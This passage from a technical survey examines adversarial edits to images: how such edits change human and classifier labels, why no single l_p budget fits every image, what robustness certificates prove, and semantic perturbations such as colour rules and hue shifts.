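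Four versions of ResNet50 guided the search. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other three were adversarially trained at l_2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers showed the resulting images to 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and nine buttons with the animals' names. People had no time limit for answering. Each session also included blue circles and triangles, which anyone paying attention would name correctly. The researchers used errors on these shapes to estimate how often a person pressed buttons at random, and corrected the results for that.

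The figures of 90% and 60% are for the classifier trained at a budget of 3. Edits of the same size guided by the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. Training at a budget of 1 was less effective than training at 3, and training at 10 brought no further gain. To be disrupted by the same amount, people needed edits about twice as large as those needed for a classifier of the same robust type that had not guided the search.

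The choice of starting photograph made a modest difference. People named the target in 51% of answers for pictures of the same animals from other sources, and in 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

### Answers and guesses

Participants had to pick one of the nine animals even if they saw none of them. Someone guessing evenly among the nine would pick something other than the original animal 89% of the time (eight times in nine), so the 90% figure is about what one would expect if the edits had only made the pictures unrecognisable. Because the original animal was always on the list, the figure does show that people could no longer make it out, but not that they saw a different animal.

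The 60% figure is better evidence of that, because guessing alone would give 11%. If some viewers saw the target and the rest guessed evenly, about 55% saw it. Real guesses are probably less even, since a viewer who sees a blurry shape with a hint of feathers will choose "bird". When the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, 70% of answers named the target, but Gaziv and colleagues say these images often looked unconvincing for some animals. A "none of these" button would have helped distinguish clear pictures of the target from vague resemblances.

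### Why blending fails at the same budget

Gaziv and colleagues compared their edits with a simpler method, which blended the original with a random photograph of the target animal and kept the result within the same budget. Up to a budget of 30, the blends never raised the share of answers naming the target above its starting level. That share passed 10% only at a budget of 47, while the best searched edits reached that point at a budget of 9.

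Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers 23% of the way from one to the other. Each pixel of the blend is 77% original and 23% target, which leaves the first animal clearly visible with the second faintly overlaid. The blend also uses much of the budget on differences unrelated to the animals, such as grass colour or lighting direction.

A searched edit can use the budget more efficiently because it builds on the original. If the original already has a dark spot about where an eye should go, the edit only has to sharpen it. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed edits at two animals at once, and these edits often merged the features of both instead of placing them side by side.

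The effect of direction is easy to calculate for a classifier. For a small edit, the change in the target's score is roughly

‖gradient‖₂ × ‖edit‖₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the edit and the gradient. An edit that follows the gradient exactly has a cosine of 1. With 150,528 channels, the cosine for random noise is typically about 1/388 in size, so noise with a norm of 30 changes the score about as much as a perfectly aimed edit with a norm of 0.08. A blend falls somewhere between the two. If its cosine were 0.1, for example, it would do the work of an aimed edit of 3.

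This approximation applies to classifiers and becomes inaccurate over long distances, but people's answers follow a similar pattern. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise with a norm of up to 30 does not change what people call an object.

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of search for the opposite purpose, to make the correct animal easier to recognise. In a task with 16 animals, people became more accurate as the budget rose. Three standard methods of image enhancement, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting, changed the pictures by average l_2 distances of 26, 43 and 106 without improving accuracy. Guessing can't explain why the search's edits helped, because a person who guesses is no more likely to be right about an edited picture than about the original.

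### The soccer ball's budget on the same scale

The soccer ball edit had an l_1.5 budget of 100, which is not directly comparable with an l_2 budget of 30. Boreiko and colleagues report that their edits at an l_1.5 budget of 50 had an average l_2 norm of 11.0. They give no l_2 figure for the soccer ball edit, but doubling every change in an edit doubles both norms, so its l_2 norm was probably somewhat above 20.

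If the edit used its whole budget, its l_2 norm was between 13.7 and 31.6. The lower value is for a change spread evenly over every channel, and the higher value is for 1,000 channels moving all the way between 0 and 1. The table shows the same conversion in the other direction, along with the size of the edit needed to repaint the ball, from the earlier calculation.

| | Soccer ball edit | Animal edits |
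|---|---|---|
| Budget | l_1.5 of 100 | l_2 of 30 |
| Possible l_2 norm | 13.7 to 31.6, probably a little over 20 | 30 |
| Possible l_1.5 norm | 100 | 93 to 219, probably above 136 |
| Pixels of the assumed ball that the budget could turn yellow | 920 | 970 |
| Progress towards yellow if the whole ball changed evenly | 11% | 20% |

The figure of 136 is correct only if the ratio between the two norms is the same as in the edits by Boreiko and colleagues. An l_2 search spreads its changes more widely, so the true value is probably higher. Most of the animal edits would therefore not have fitted within the soccer ball's budget.

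But the larger budget would not have been enough to repaint the ball either. It covers only 50 more yellow pixels, because the l_2 norm squares each change and large changes use up the budget quickly. Repainting the whole ball takes an l_2 norm of 153, about five times the budget that worked for animals.

### Why the animals changed and the ball did not

The most likely reason is that dogs, birds and primates can all be brown, so an edit can keep most of the original colours and change the parts that identify the animal. An l_2 budget of 30 is enough to change every channel by 0.3 across a patch of 58 by 58 pixels, which is large enough for eyes and a muzzle or beak. The soccer ball's black panels cover a much larger area and need much larger changes.

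The targets were also broader than "tennis ball". "Dog" includes every breed in any pose, so the search could move towards whichever dog best suited the picture. A tennis ball has one usual colour and varies little in shape. In the soccer ball experiment, the classifier had to favour "tennis ball" over 999 other classes, many of them equally narrow.

The list of answers probably helped the animal edits too. If viewers had been asked to choose between nine kinds of ball for the soccer ball edit, some might have picked "tennis ball" because of a yellowish tint or a fuzzy texture, even though they would not have described the picture that way unprompted. The question viewers are asked also matters. At an l_2 budget of 12, raters in Boreiko and colleagues' user study found meaningful features of the target in 64.0% of cases, while the edits by Gaziv and colleagues had only just begun to change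 people's answers at that size. The two studies used different pictures and classifiers, but a viewer can also see features of a cheetah in a picture and still call it a cougar.

Viewing time is a weaker explanation. In follow-up tests, Gaziv and colleagues varied it from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little change in how often the edits hid the original animal. Readers look at a figure in a paper for much longer than 800 milliseconds, so the tests do not rule out an effect of careful inspection.

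Finally, the soccer ball is one picture, while the 60% is an average over many pictures and targets. About 40% of answers in the animal experiment did not name the target, so some of those edits must have failed too. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that several other categories, but not all, probably lie near a typical photograph. To test whether colour makes the difference, someone could repeat the experiment on soccer balls, with golf balls and tennis balls as targets and the same viewing time.

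### CIFAR-10 images with unlimited viewing time

People who inspect an edited image carefully do not always give it the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues let their raters work at home over several days, with no time limit, on CIFAR-10 images that the team's best classifier had misclassified. The edits changed each channel by at most 8/255, or 0.031. Spread evenly over all channels, the soccer ball's budget would allow a change of 0.035 per channel and the animal budget 0.077, so these edits were small even for the size of the pictures.

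Three team members and GPT-4 each assigned every image to one of ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one of the people chose it with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, and 39% of those 727 clearly showed another class. In one of them, a horse had come to look like a dog.

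An unrecognisable image would rarely pass the rule by luck. If all four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would be right only about 5% of the time. However, the rule did not require the raters to have recognised the unedited version, so some of the 727 may have been hard to identify from the start.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the whole attacked test set. They assumed people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. People averaged about 64% on the other 2,629, which brought the estimated overall accuracy to 90.46%. GPT-4 got only 44.12% of those 2,629 images right, so including its score would have lowered the estimate.

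The attacks caused only part of the missing 9.5 percentage points. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the edited images than on the unedited ones, which implies that they also mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unedited images, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. About a third of the shortfall therefore comes from images that were already difficult before the attack.

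Other features of the study could make the estimate too low. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that people were supposed to get right. The attack also targeted weaknesses in a classifier, and an attack aimed directly at human vision, if one were possible, might fool people more often.

The team found some support in a separate forecast. They trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results, which suggested that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. That is close to 90.46%, but the match may be partly luck, because attacks on a different classifier would have produced different images for people to label.

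The raters knew the images had been edited, so they might have looked for traces of the original object that an unsuspecting viewer would miss. If they did, 727 is too low. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public online quiz so others could repeat the test.

### Where the CIFAR-10 benchmark stands

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for this task, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under attack. It still counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label. None of the CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel compared came out after 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues as number one. Its accuracy under attack was 73.71%, while the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison is 75.28%, so the record has barely changed.

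Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. Removing them raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid images make a perfect score impossible, but they are not the main reason classifiers do worse than people.

Removing the 727 images would not fix the problem permanently either, because an attack on another classifier could make different images invalid. People would have to check the new edits as well.

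### Pictures that divide people

These studies mostly combine several people's answers, which can hide disagreement. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, deliberately made pictures that different people would label differently. They used a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits and steered it towards images that one classifier labelled as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. In a second method, they looked for images where a single classifier gave the two digits equal probability.

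Excluding careless participants left 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Nearly everyone chose the same digit for some of these images, but more than half of all the images produced real disagreement. Wei and colleagues report similar results for natural photographs, where disagreement was easier to produce than with digits.

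They then trained classifiers to predict individual people's answers, with only about 500 answers per person to learn from. In a second experiment, they paired up 18 participants and generated images meant to make the two members of each pair see different digits. Among images on which the two people chose different intended digits, the share on which each person chose the digit meant for them was about 12% higher than for images not made for that pair.

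These differences complicate the idea of a class-change distance. An edit large enough to change one person's label may be too small to change another's, so a researcher has to decide whose answer counts, or what share of viewers must agree. The experiments do not show how small such an edit can be, because Wei and colleagues set no pixel budget.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

Robust classifiers guided the searches that produced both the animal and CIFAR-10 edits. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such classifiers match human judgement, using images on which two of them confidently disagreed. If one classifier labels a picture "lion" and the other "race car", asking people what they see can show which classifier is closer to their judgement.

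The study used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained against edits of up to 4/255 per channel. A program made each image by searching the inputs of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, until two of the classifiers were confident in different target labels. The search had no starting photograph and no pixel budget. Sixty people labelled 1,008 images, with ten answers for each image. They chose between the two classifiers' labels and rated their confidence, with no time limit.

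Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers about 86% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the classifiers matched their answer no more often than chance.

Every image had two possible answers, and the two classifiers always favoured different ones, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. The four classifiers' scores therefore had to average 50%, but one could still have scored much higher at the others' expense. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues showed that a classifier with human-like preferences would have reached about 86%. None of the four came close, but their near-50% scores do not show that their answers are generally unrelated to what people see.

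Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images, give a fairer measure of general agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attack agreed with people no more often than the rest. The search selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, which makes them unusually difficult, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs.

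This does not overturn the main finding of Gaziv and colleagues, which rests on what people reported seeing. Those reports remain valid even if the classifier that guided the edits disagrees with people about other pictures. Reznik and colleagues accept that robust classifiers share some sensitivities with human vision, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) provides further evidence. It altered images without changing a network's response, and found that people recognised the altered images more easily when the network was robust.

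The studies also differ in which classifiers they tested. The classifier that worked best for guiding the animal edits was trained against l_2 edits, and Gaziv and colleagues found that classifiers trained against l_infinity edits were much less effective at guiding images toward a chosen target. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers trained against l_infinity edits and say their results may not extend to other forms of robustness.

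Their explanation for the mismatch is that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only close to the training photographs and doesn't determine where category boundaries lie farther away. This is plausible for images from a generator, but it doesn't fully fit the animal edits. Those edits worked at ten times the budget used in training, so some agreement with human judgement evidently extends well beyond the region the training covers.

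The newer study weakens a broader claim by Gaziv and colleagues, that current models are accurate enough to consistently guide researchers to small edits that change what people see. A robust classifier can identify a change that people will also see, but researchers still need to test it on people, however high the classifier's confidence.

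## Why no single budget fits every image

An edit about as large as the one that failed on the soccer ball can completely replace a small object. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) replaced the ball in an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" with a strawberry. That edit had an l_2 norm of 23.2, while the soccer ball edit's was probably a little over 20. Another edit to the tennis ball photograph was barely visible, although its norm was slightly larger, at 24.3. No l_2 budget can include the barely visible edit and exclude the strawberry. A budget of 24.3 would require the classifier to call the strawberry a tennis ball, and a budget of 23 would not cover the barely visible edit.

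Jacobsen and colleagues call the example ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects. The edit may also be easier to see than "barely visible" suggests. On a 224 by 224 image, an edit with a norm of 24.3, spread evenly, would change every channel of every pixel by about 16/255, and most viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's test noticed edits half that size. But noticing an edit doesn't change the label, so the conflict remains.

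### Size and colour, not closeness of meaning

A soccer ball is closer in meaning to a tennis ball than a strawberry is, yet turning the tennis ball into a strawberry took a much smaller edit than repainting the soccer ball would. A rough estimate like the one for the soccer ball shows why. Suppose that changing tennis-ball yellow to strawberry red lowers the green channel from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves red and blue unchanged. Each recoloured pixel then adds 0.64 to the sum of squared changes, and the size of the edit is the square root of that sum. An edit of size 23.2 could therefore recolour about 840 pixels, or a disc about 33 pixels wide.

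| Change | Object 33 pixels wide | Object 179 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball to strawberry | 23 | 127 |
| Soccer ball to tennis ball | 28 | 153 |

Enlarging the object multiplies the l_2 norm by 5.5, while starting from black and white instead of yellow increases it by only about a fifth. The calculation does not include how closely the two objects are related.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give two similar examples. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an edit of l_2 norm 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of norm 22. Random noise of the same norms was imperceptible. They expect the problem in any dataset with small objects, because a small edit can cover one up.

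Very large edits can also leave an object's class unchanged. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a rose hip, the fruit of a rose, edited in several ways, each with an l_infinity norm of 240/255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or stronger colour saturation, but a different edit with the same norm changed the class.

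### Two ways for a classifier to fail

Tramèr and colleagues describe these conflicts with an "oracle", an idealised human labeller who gives every possible image one label or declares it unrecognisable. They write the class-change distance of an image x as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which the oracle assigns x + Δ to a different class

Edits that merely make the object unrecognisable do not count.

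Starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly, an edit within the budget can expose two opposite errors:

- A sensitivity example is an ordinary adversarial example: the classifier's answer changes, although the object is supposed to stay the same.
- An invariance example changes the human label to another class, but the classifier's answer stays the same.

The limit on the size of the edit matters for invariance examples too. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with any ordinary 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3, which would reveal nothing new.

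Making a classifier less sensitive to small edits can make it miss more real changes of object. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image. It has no sensitivity examples because no edit can change its answer, but its answer also stays the same whenever the object really changes.

### Why every radius fails

A distance is aligned with the oracle if, measured from any image, every image with the same label is closer than every image with a different label. Under this strict requirement, a dark, blurred photograph of a tennis ball would have to be closer to a sharp one than any photograph of a strawberry is. The l_2 norm fails this requirement on the edits at 23.2 and 24.3.

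Where a norm fails in this way, some harmless edit is at least as large as the smallest edit that changes the object. If the budget is below the size of that smallest edit, the class-change distance, the harmless edit lies outside the ball and the classifier may misclassify the edited image. If the budget is above that distance, the ball includes an image of a different object, and the classifier learns to give it the old label.

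These two risks are not equally certain. A classifier can still be right about images outside its budget, but if it is robust throughout a ball that is centered on another object and contains a strawberry, it must mislabel the strawberry. This is a good reason to prefer small budgets. The argument also applies to each image separately, so setting every photograph's budget by its exact class-change distance would prevent invariance examples but would not cover all the harmless edits.

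### Why an aligned distance is hard to build

Tramèr and colleagues state in Lemma 4 that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone with such a distance could keep one labelled picture per class and give each new image the label of the nearest picture. Alignment guarantees that the nearest picture comes from the correct class, so 1,000 pictures would be enough to label any image belonging to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

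The proof also works in reverse. Given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance contains no information beyond the labels, and computing it requires the classifier, so it can't help anyone build the classifier.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment, so it does not rule out distances that are imperfect but better than l_p norms. Even perfect alignment would not guarantee that one budget fits all images. Suppose any two soccer balls are at most 1 apart, any two volleyballs are too, and the two groups are 2 apart. Dogs can be up to 5 apart, and every dog is more than 5 from any ball. This distance is aligned, but a budget large enough to cover all the variety among dogs would also allow an edit that turns a soccer ball into a volleyball.

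Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by measuring how varied the images in a class are. They generated images that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to one class with at least 90% confidence. These varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a class, by the same measure, varied in only about 10. Across 18 classifiers, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, but even the best had classes with far more dimensions than the photographs. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between classifiers and people, because people also recognise drawings and other pictures unlike the photographs in the dataset. Still, it supports the idea that full robustness requires a classifier to learn roughly where people's categories end.

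### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers ignore real changes. They used MNIST, the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. For each digit, a program searched training images of other digits for one that nearly matched, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. It then edited the original towards the match.

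Some edits had an l_infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4. Others aimed for a low l_0 count, the number of pixels changed. For these, the program divided the changed pixels into groups and tried leaving some groups out. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, only required removing the strokes that close the loops. Successful l_0 edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unedited. An edit counted as a success if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label.

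| Edit | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l_0, automated | 55% |
| l_infinity of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l_infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_infinity of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l_infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The l_0 figure is uncertain. The paper reports 55 successes among 100 edits, but it also reports 34 digits that kept their label and 18 with no agreement, for a total of 107. The 2019 paper gives 48 successes in its text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in its table. Its figures for l_infinity edits at 0.3 also differ, with 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The higher figures may include digits for which a new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70%. Either way, the edits changed what people saw in a large share of cases.

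The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much an automated search can miss, so the 37% is a poor guide to how many digits an edit of 0.4 can change. Someone who knows which stroke separates a 4 from a 9 can put the whole change into that stroke, while the program has to move the image towards an existing digit.

### A certified classifier that was wrong

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues built an MNIST classifier with a proof of its robustness. For 87% of test images, the proof guarantees that no l_infinity edit of up to 0.4 can change the classifier's answer from correct to wrong, as long as the original label still counts as correct.

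Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 automated edits at 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten digits. The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automated edits, but 63% fits better with the finding that people relabelled 37% of them.

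Other robust classifiers made the same mistake. The table compares their accuracy under attack, measured against the original labels, with how often they agreed with people on digits that people had relabelled.

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | Accuracy under attack at 0.4 | Agreement on relabelled digits, 0.3 | Agreement on relabelled digits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
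| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Rounding each pixel to black or white gives a simple example of the error. An edit of 0.4 can draw a dark grey stroke on a black background, turning a 1 into a 4. People see the stroke, but rounding turns it back to black before the classifier assigns a label.

The agreement figures come from only a few dozen images, and the undefended network's advantage at 0.3 is uncertain. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network also got every relabelled l_infinity digit wrong. A separate experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing because it varied only the training budget. As they raised the budget from 0 to 0.4, classifiers agreed with people less and less often on the relabelled digits. Even a classifier trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on edits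 of 0.3 and above, although its robustness to ordinary attacks hardly extended that far.

### How the wrong features pass the test

A classifier can ignore visible strokes and still score well on ordinary MNIST digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and that the dataset contains few or no images like the edited ones. Crude features can therefore predict the label. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and an edit of 0.4 barely changes that number.

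They also built a mathematical example with two important features. The first determines the true label, and an edit slightly above 0.5 can reverse it. The second happens to match the label in almost all the training data, and no edit below 1 can reverse it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate and robust at a budget of 0.99. But it is wrong whenever an edit reverses the first feature, and neither ordinary test images nor standard attacks would reveal this.

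*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The researchers used a diffusion model to make 20 small edits of each of 10,000 training images, two aimed at each class. As the training budget rose, robust classifiers increasingly gave the edited images their old labels. These classifiers were also more likely to misclassify unedited training images that lay close to edits of another class. The edits' labels were the diffusion model's target classes rather than human judgments, although ordinary classifiers mostly confirmed them. Some SVHN edits had visibly failed, so the evidence is weaker than for MNIST.

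On SVHN, adversarial training collapsed at l_2 budgets of 0.5 and above. Many edits that changed an image's class had a norm of about 1, so a budget of 0.5 allowed edits half that size and could make the labels ambiguous. Yeats and colleagues suggest this ambiguity as a possible reason for the collapse but did not test it.

### Smaller budgets and better training data

The simplest response is to choose a cautious budget for each dataset. Fawzi and colleagues averaged the l_2 distance from each training image to the nearest one of the opposite class and assumed that edits a tenth that size were safe. They also showed that the right norm depends on the images. In a made-up set of drawings of basketballs and soccer balls, with details in white and light grey, any two images differed by less than 0.11 under l_infinity. An l_infinity budget of 0.11 would therefore allow a basketball to become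 a soccer ball, while an l_2 budget covering the same volume would not.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN. Such limits reduce the number of invariance examples but do not eliminate them, as the invalid CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 show.

Training with a smaller budget also preserves more accuracy. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, reports 87.9% accuracy on unedited CIFAR-10 images after training at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute part of the loss at large budgets to contradictory labels. At 16/255, an edited frog can look partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". Contradictory labels can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy already falls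 eight points between 4/255 and 8/255, where few edits change what a person would call the image.

Another remedy is to vary the training images in ways that do not affect the label. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits before adding the attack, which made clues such as the exact position of a stroke less reliable. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on relabelled digits, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

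Addepalli and colleagues instead changed what the classifier learns from large edits. Their method uses ordinary adversarial training for edits up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of edit from 12/255 to 16/255. The first kind is designed to keep the object recognisable, and the classifier is trained to give the same answer as for the original. The second kind is likely to change the object, and the classifier is trained to match a mixture of its answers to the original and to a heavily edited version.

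With the largest CIFAR-10 network tested, accuracy under attack at 16/255 was 35.3%, up from 30.9% with a leading earlier method, while accuracy on unedited images stayed at about 85%. The attacks in that test usually leave the object recognisable. But training used the classifier's own answers in place of human labels, so any error in its boundary between frogs and deer could reinforce itself.

### A budget for each image

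Contrast is one reason to vary the budget between photographs. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images changed class at smaller l_infinity budgets than high-contrast ones. They showed this with example images and did not test it with viewers, but it makes sense because a faint outline takes less change to erase than a sharp black one. The right budget also depends on the classes. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to confuse than others.

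Several training methods already set a budget for each image. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two, Max-Margin Adversarial training and Customized Adversarial Training. Max-Margin Adversarial training adjusts the budget according to how far an image must change before the classifier's label changes. That distance can be very different from the change needed for a person to label the image differently, so the method can make training more efficient without preventing invariance examples.

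Muthukumar and colleagues vary the budget by direction as well as by image, which addresses the tennis ball problem more directly. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the human label. An edit's threat is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

(how far the edit moves in that direction) ÷ (how far the image can move in that direction before its label changes)

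Suppose the label changes once an image has moved a distance of 100 in some direction. An edit with an l_2 norm of 30 in exactly that direction scores 0.3. Random noise with the same norm on a 224 by 224 image typically moves it less than 0.1 in that direction, and scores below 0.001. The measure can therefore allow a lot of noise while restricting small edits towards another class. In tests on ImageNet, some noise, blur and compression edits had low scores despite their large l_p norms.

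Calculating the score exactly would require knowing where people's labels change, which is the same difficulty as in Lemma 4. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from nearby training images of other classes. This estimate could miss an edit that turns the tennis ball into a strawberry. The direction from the tennis ball photograph to a typical strawberry photograph consists mostly of differences in background, so an edit that changes only the ball would move the image only slightly in that direction and probably get a low score. Gaziv and colleagues' animal edits suggest the same weakness, since their search changed people's answers at budgets where blending in a real photograph did not.

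### What a certificate still proves

A certificate of robustness is a proof about one classifier, one image and one budget. If F(x) is the classifier's answer, the certificate guarantees that

F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend proofs of robustness to small ℓp edits, even though they accept that nobody can formalise semantic similarity. They consider this robustness a minimum requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses. A certificate also rules out future attacks within the certified bound, whereas a classifier that survives current attacks may fail against a stronger one. Most practical certifiers, however, can fail to find a proof even when the classifier is robust.

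None of this depends on what people see. Muthukumar and colleagues likewise note that robust accuracy in general measures whether an answer stays the same, not whether it is still right. The certificate for the MNIST classifier remains mathematically valid, but at 0.4 it covers images that people read as a different digit. Concluding that every answer in the ball around an image is correct also requires human labels to show that the budget is smaller than that image's class-change distance.

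Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk by leading users to expect more than a certificate provides. Zhao notes that the norm and the radius are part of what "robust" means, so "87% robust" is incomplete without "to l_infinity edits of up to 0.4, judged by the original labels".

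## Edits and distances that follow the content of an image

A pixel budget adds up the change to every channel of the soccer ball, although "make the ball yellow" is a single instruction. Researchers have tried measures closer to such an instruction, based on a rule for changing colours, settings such as hue or angle, the responses of a trained network, or guidance from a model that generates realistic pictures. No such measure can match people's labels perfectly without solving the classification task (Tramèr and colleagues, Lemma 4), but an imperfect one could still suit the soccer ball better than an l_p norm.

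### One rule for all pixels of a colour

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) edit an image by applying the same function to every pixel's colour. Pixels that start the same colour therefore end the same colour, whereas an ordinary pixel edit can change each one separately.

A colour rule needs only two entries to repaint the black and white soccer ball assumed earlier, one changing white to the tennis-ball yellow (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) and one changing black to the same yellow. The rule takes six numbers instead of separate changes to 75,264 channels, and it is the same for a ball of any size.

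To keep their edits hard to see, Laidlaw and Feizi cap how far any colour can move along each axis of the colour space. Repainting the ball would need a cap of 0.9, because black has to gain that much green. This equals the edit's l_infinity norm, so the cap is no easier to meet than an l_infinity budget. They also want similar colours to move in similar ways, so their program defines the movement on a grid of colours, interpolates between the grid points and penalises neighbouring points that move differently.

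This smoothness penalty is a serious obstacle for the soccer ball. For two colours to become identical, their movements must differ by exactly the distance between them. Black and white are √3 (about 1.73) apart, the greatest distance in the RGB cube. Turning white yellow and leaving black alone requires their movements to differ by only 0.83, but the result is a yellow soccer ball with black panels.

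A colour rule also ignores position, so white lines on the pitch and a player's black boots would turn yellow along with the ball. The rule also cannot draw a seam across a plain white panel, because it has to change all the panel's pixels in the same way.

Laidlaw and Feizi also combine colour rules with small changes to individual pixels, and prove for greyscale images that the combination allows edits that neither allows alone. For the soccer ball, a colour rule could add the yellow. An l_1.5 budget of 100, measured from the recoloured picture, would then be enough to turn about 1,200 pixels white, making a seam four pixels wide and 300 long on a ball 179 pixels wide. A person might well accept the result as a tennis ball.

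In their own experiments, Laidlaw and Feizi looked for edits that nobody would notice. Colour rules alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%, and combining them with other attacks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 3.6%. Rules defined in RGB left bright green artefacts, so they preferred CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences.

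### Limits on hue, rotation and occlusion

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measure an edit by its settings, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of by its pixel changes. This is useful because a rotation can change many pixels without changing the object. If rotating the soccer ball moved every black pixel onto a white area, the l_1.5 change would be about 1,270, more than the 900 needed to repaint the ball yellow. The picture would still show the same ball, and a single angle would describe the edit.

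Changing the hue does nothing to the soccer ball. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate a pixel's colour from its hue h, saturation s and lightness l:

(R, G, B) = d · φ(h) + m, with d = (1 − |2l − 1|) · s and m = l − d/2

Here φ(h) is the pure colour for hue h, and m is added to each channel. For white (lightness 1) and black (lightness 0), d is 0, so the hue has no effect.

Changing the hue works much better for the tennis ball that Jacobsen and colleagues replaced with a strawberry. The yellow assumed for the ball has a hue of about 69°, and the red assumed for the strawberry about 351°. Rotating the hue by 77° and lowering the lightness by 0.1 converts one colour into the other, whatever the size of the ball. But the rotation would apply to the whole picture, so a pure green background would become orange.

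Changing the contrast and brightness could remove the black panels. This edit replaces each channel value x with (1 + c)x + b and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. At c = −1 and b = 0.84, it turns the whole picture, including the ball, a uniform light grey. Recolouring the ball this grey requires a smaller l_1.5 change than recolouring it any other single colour. Occlusion covers part of the image with a square patch, using two numbers for the patch's position and one for its size. It can hide the soccer ball but cannot replace it with a tennis ball.

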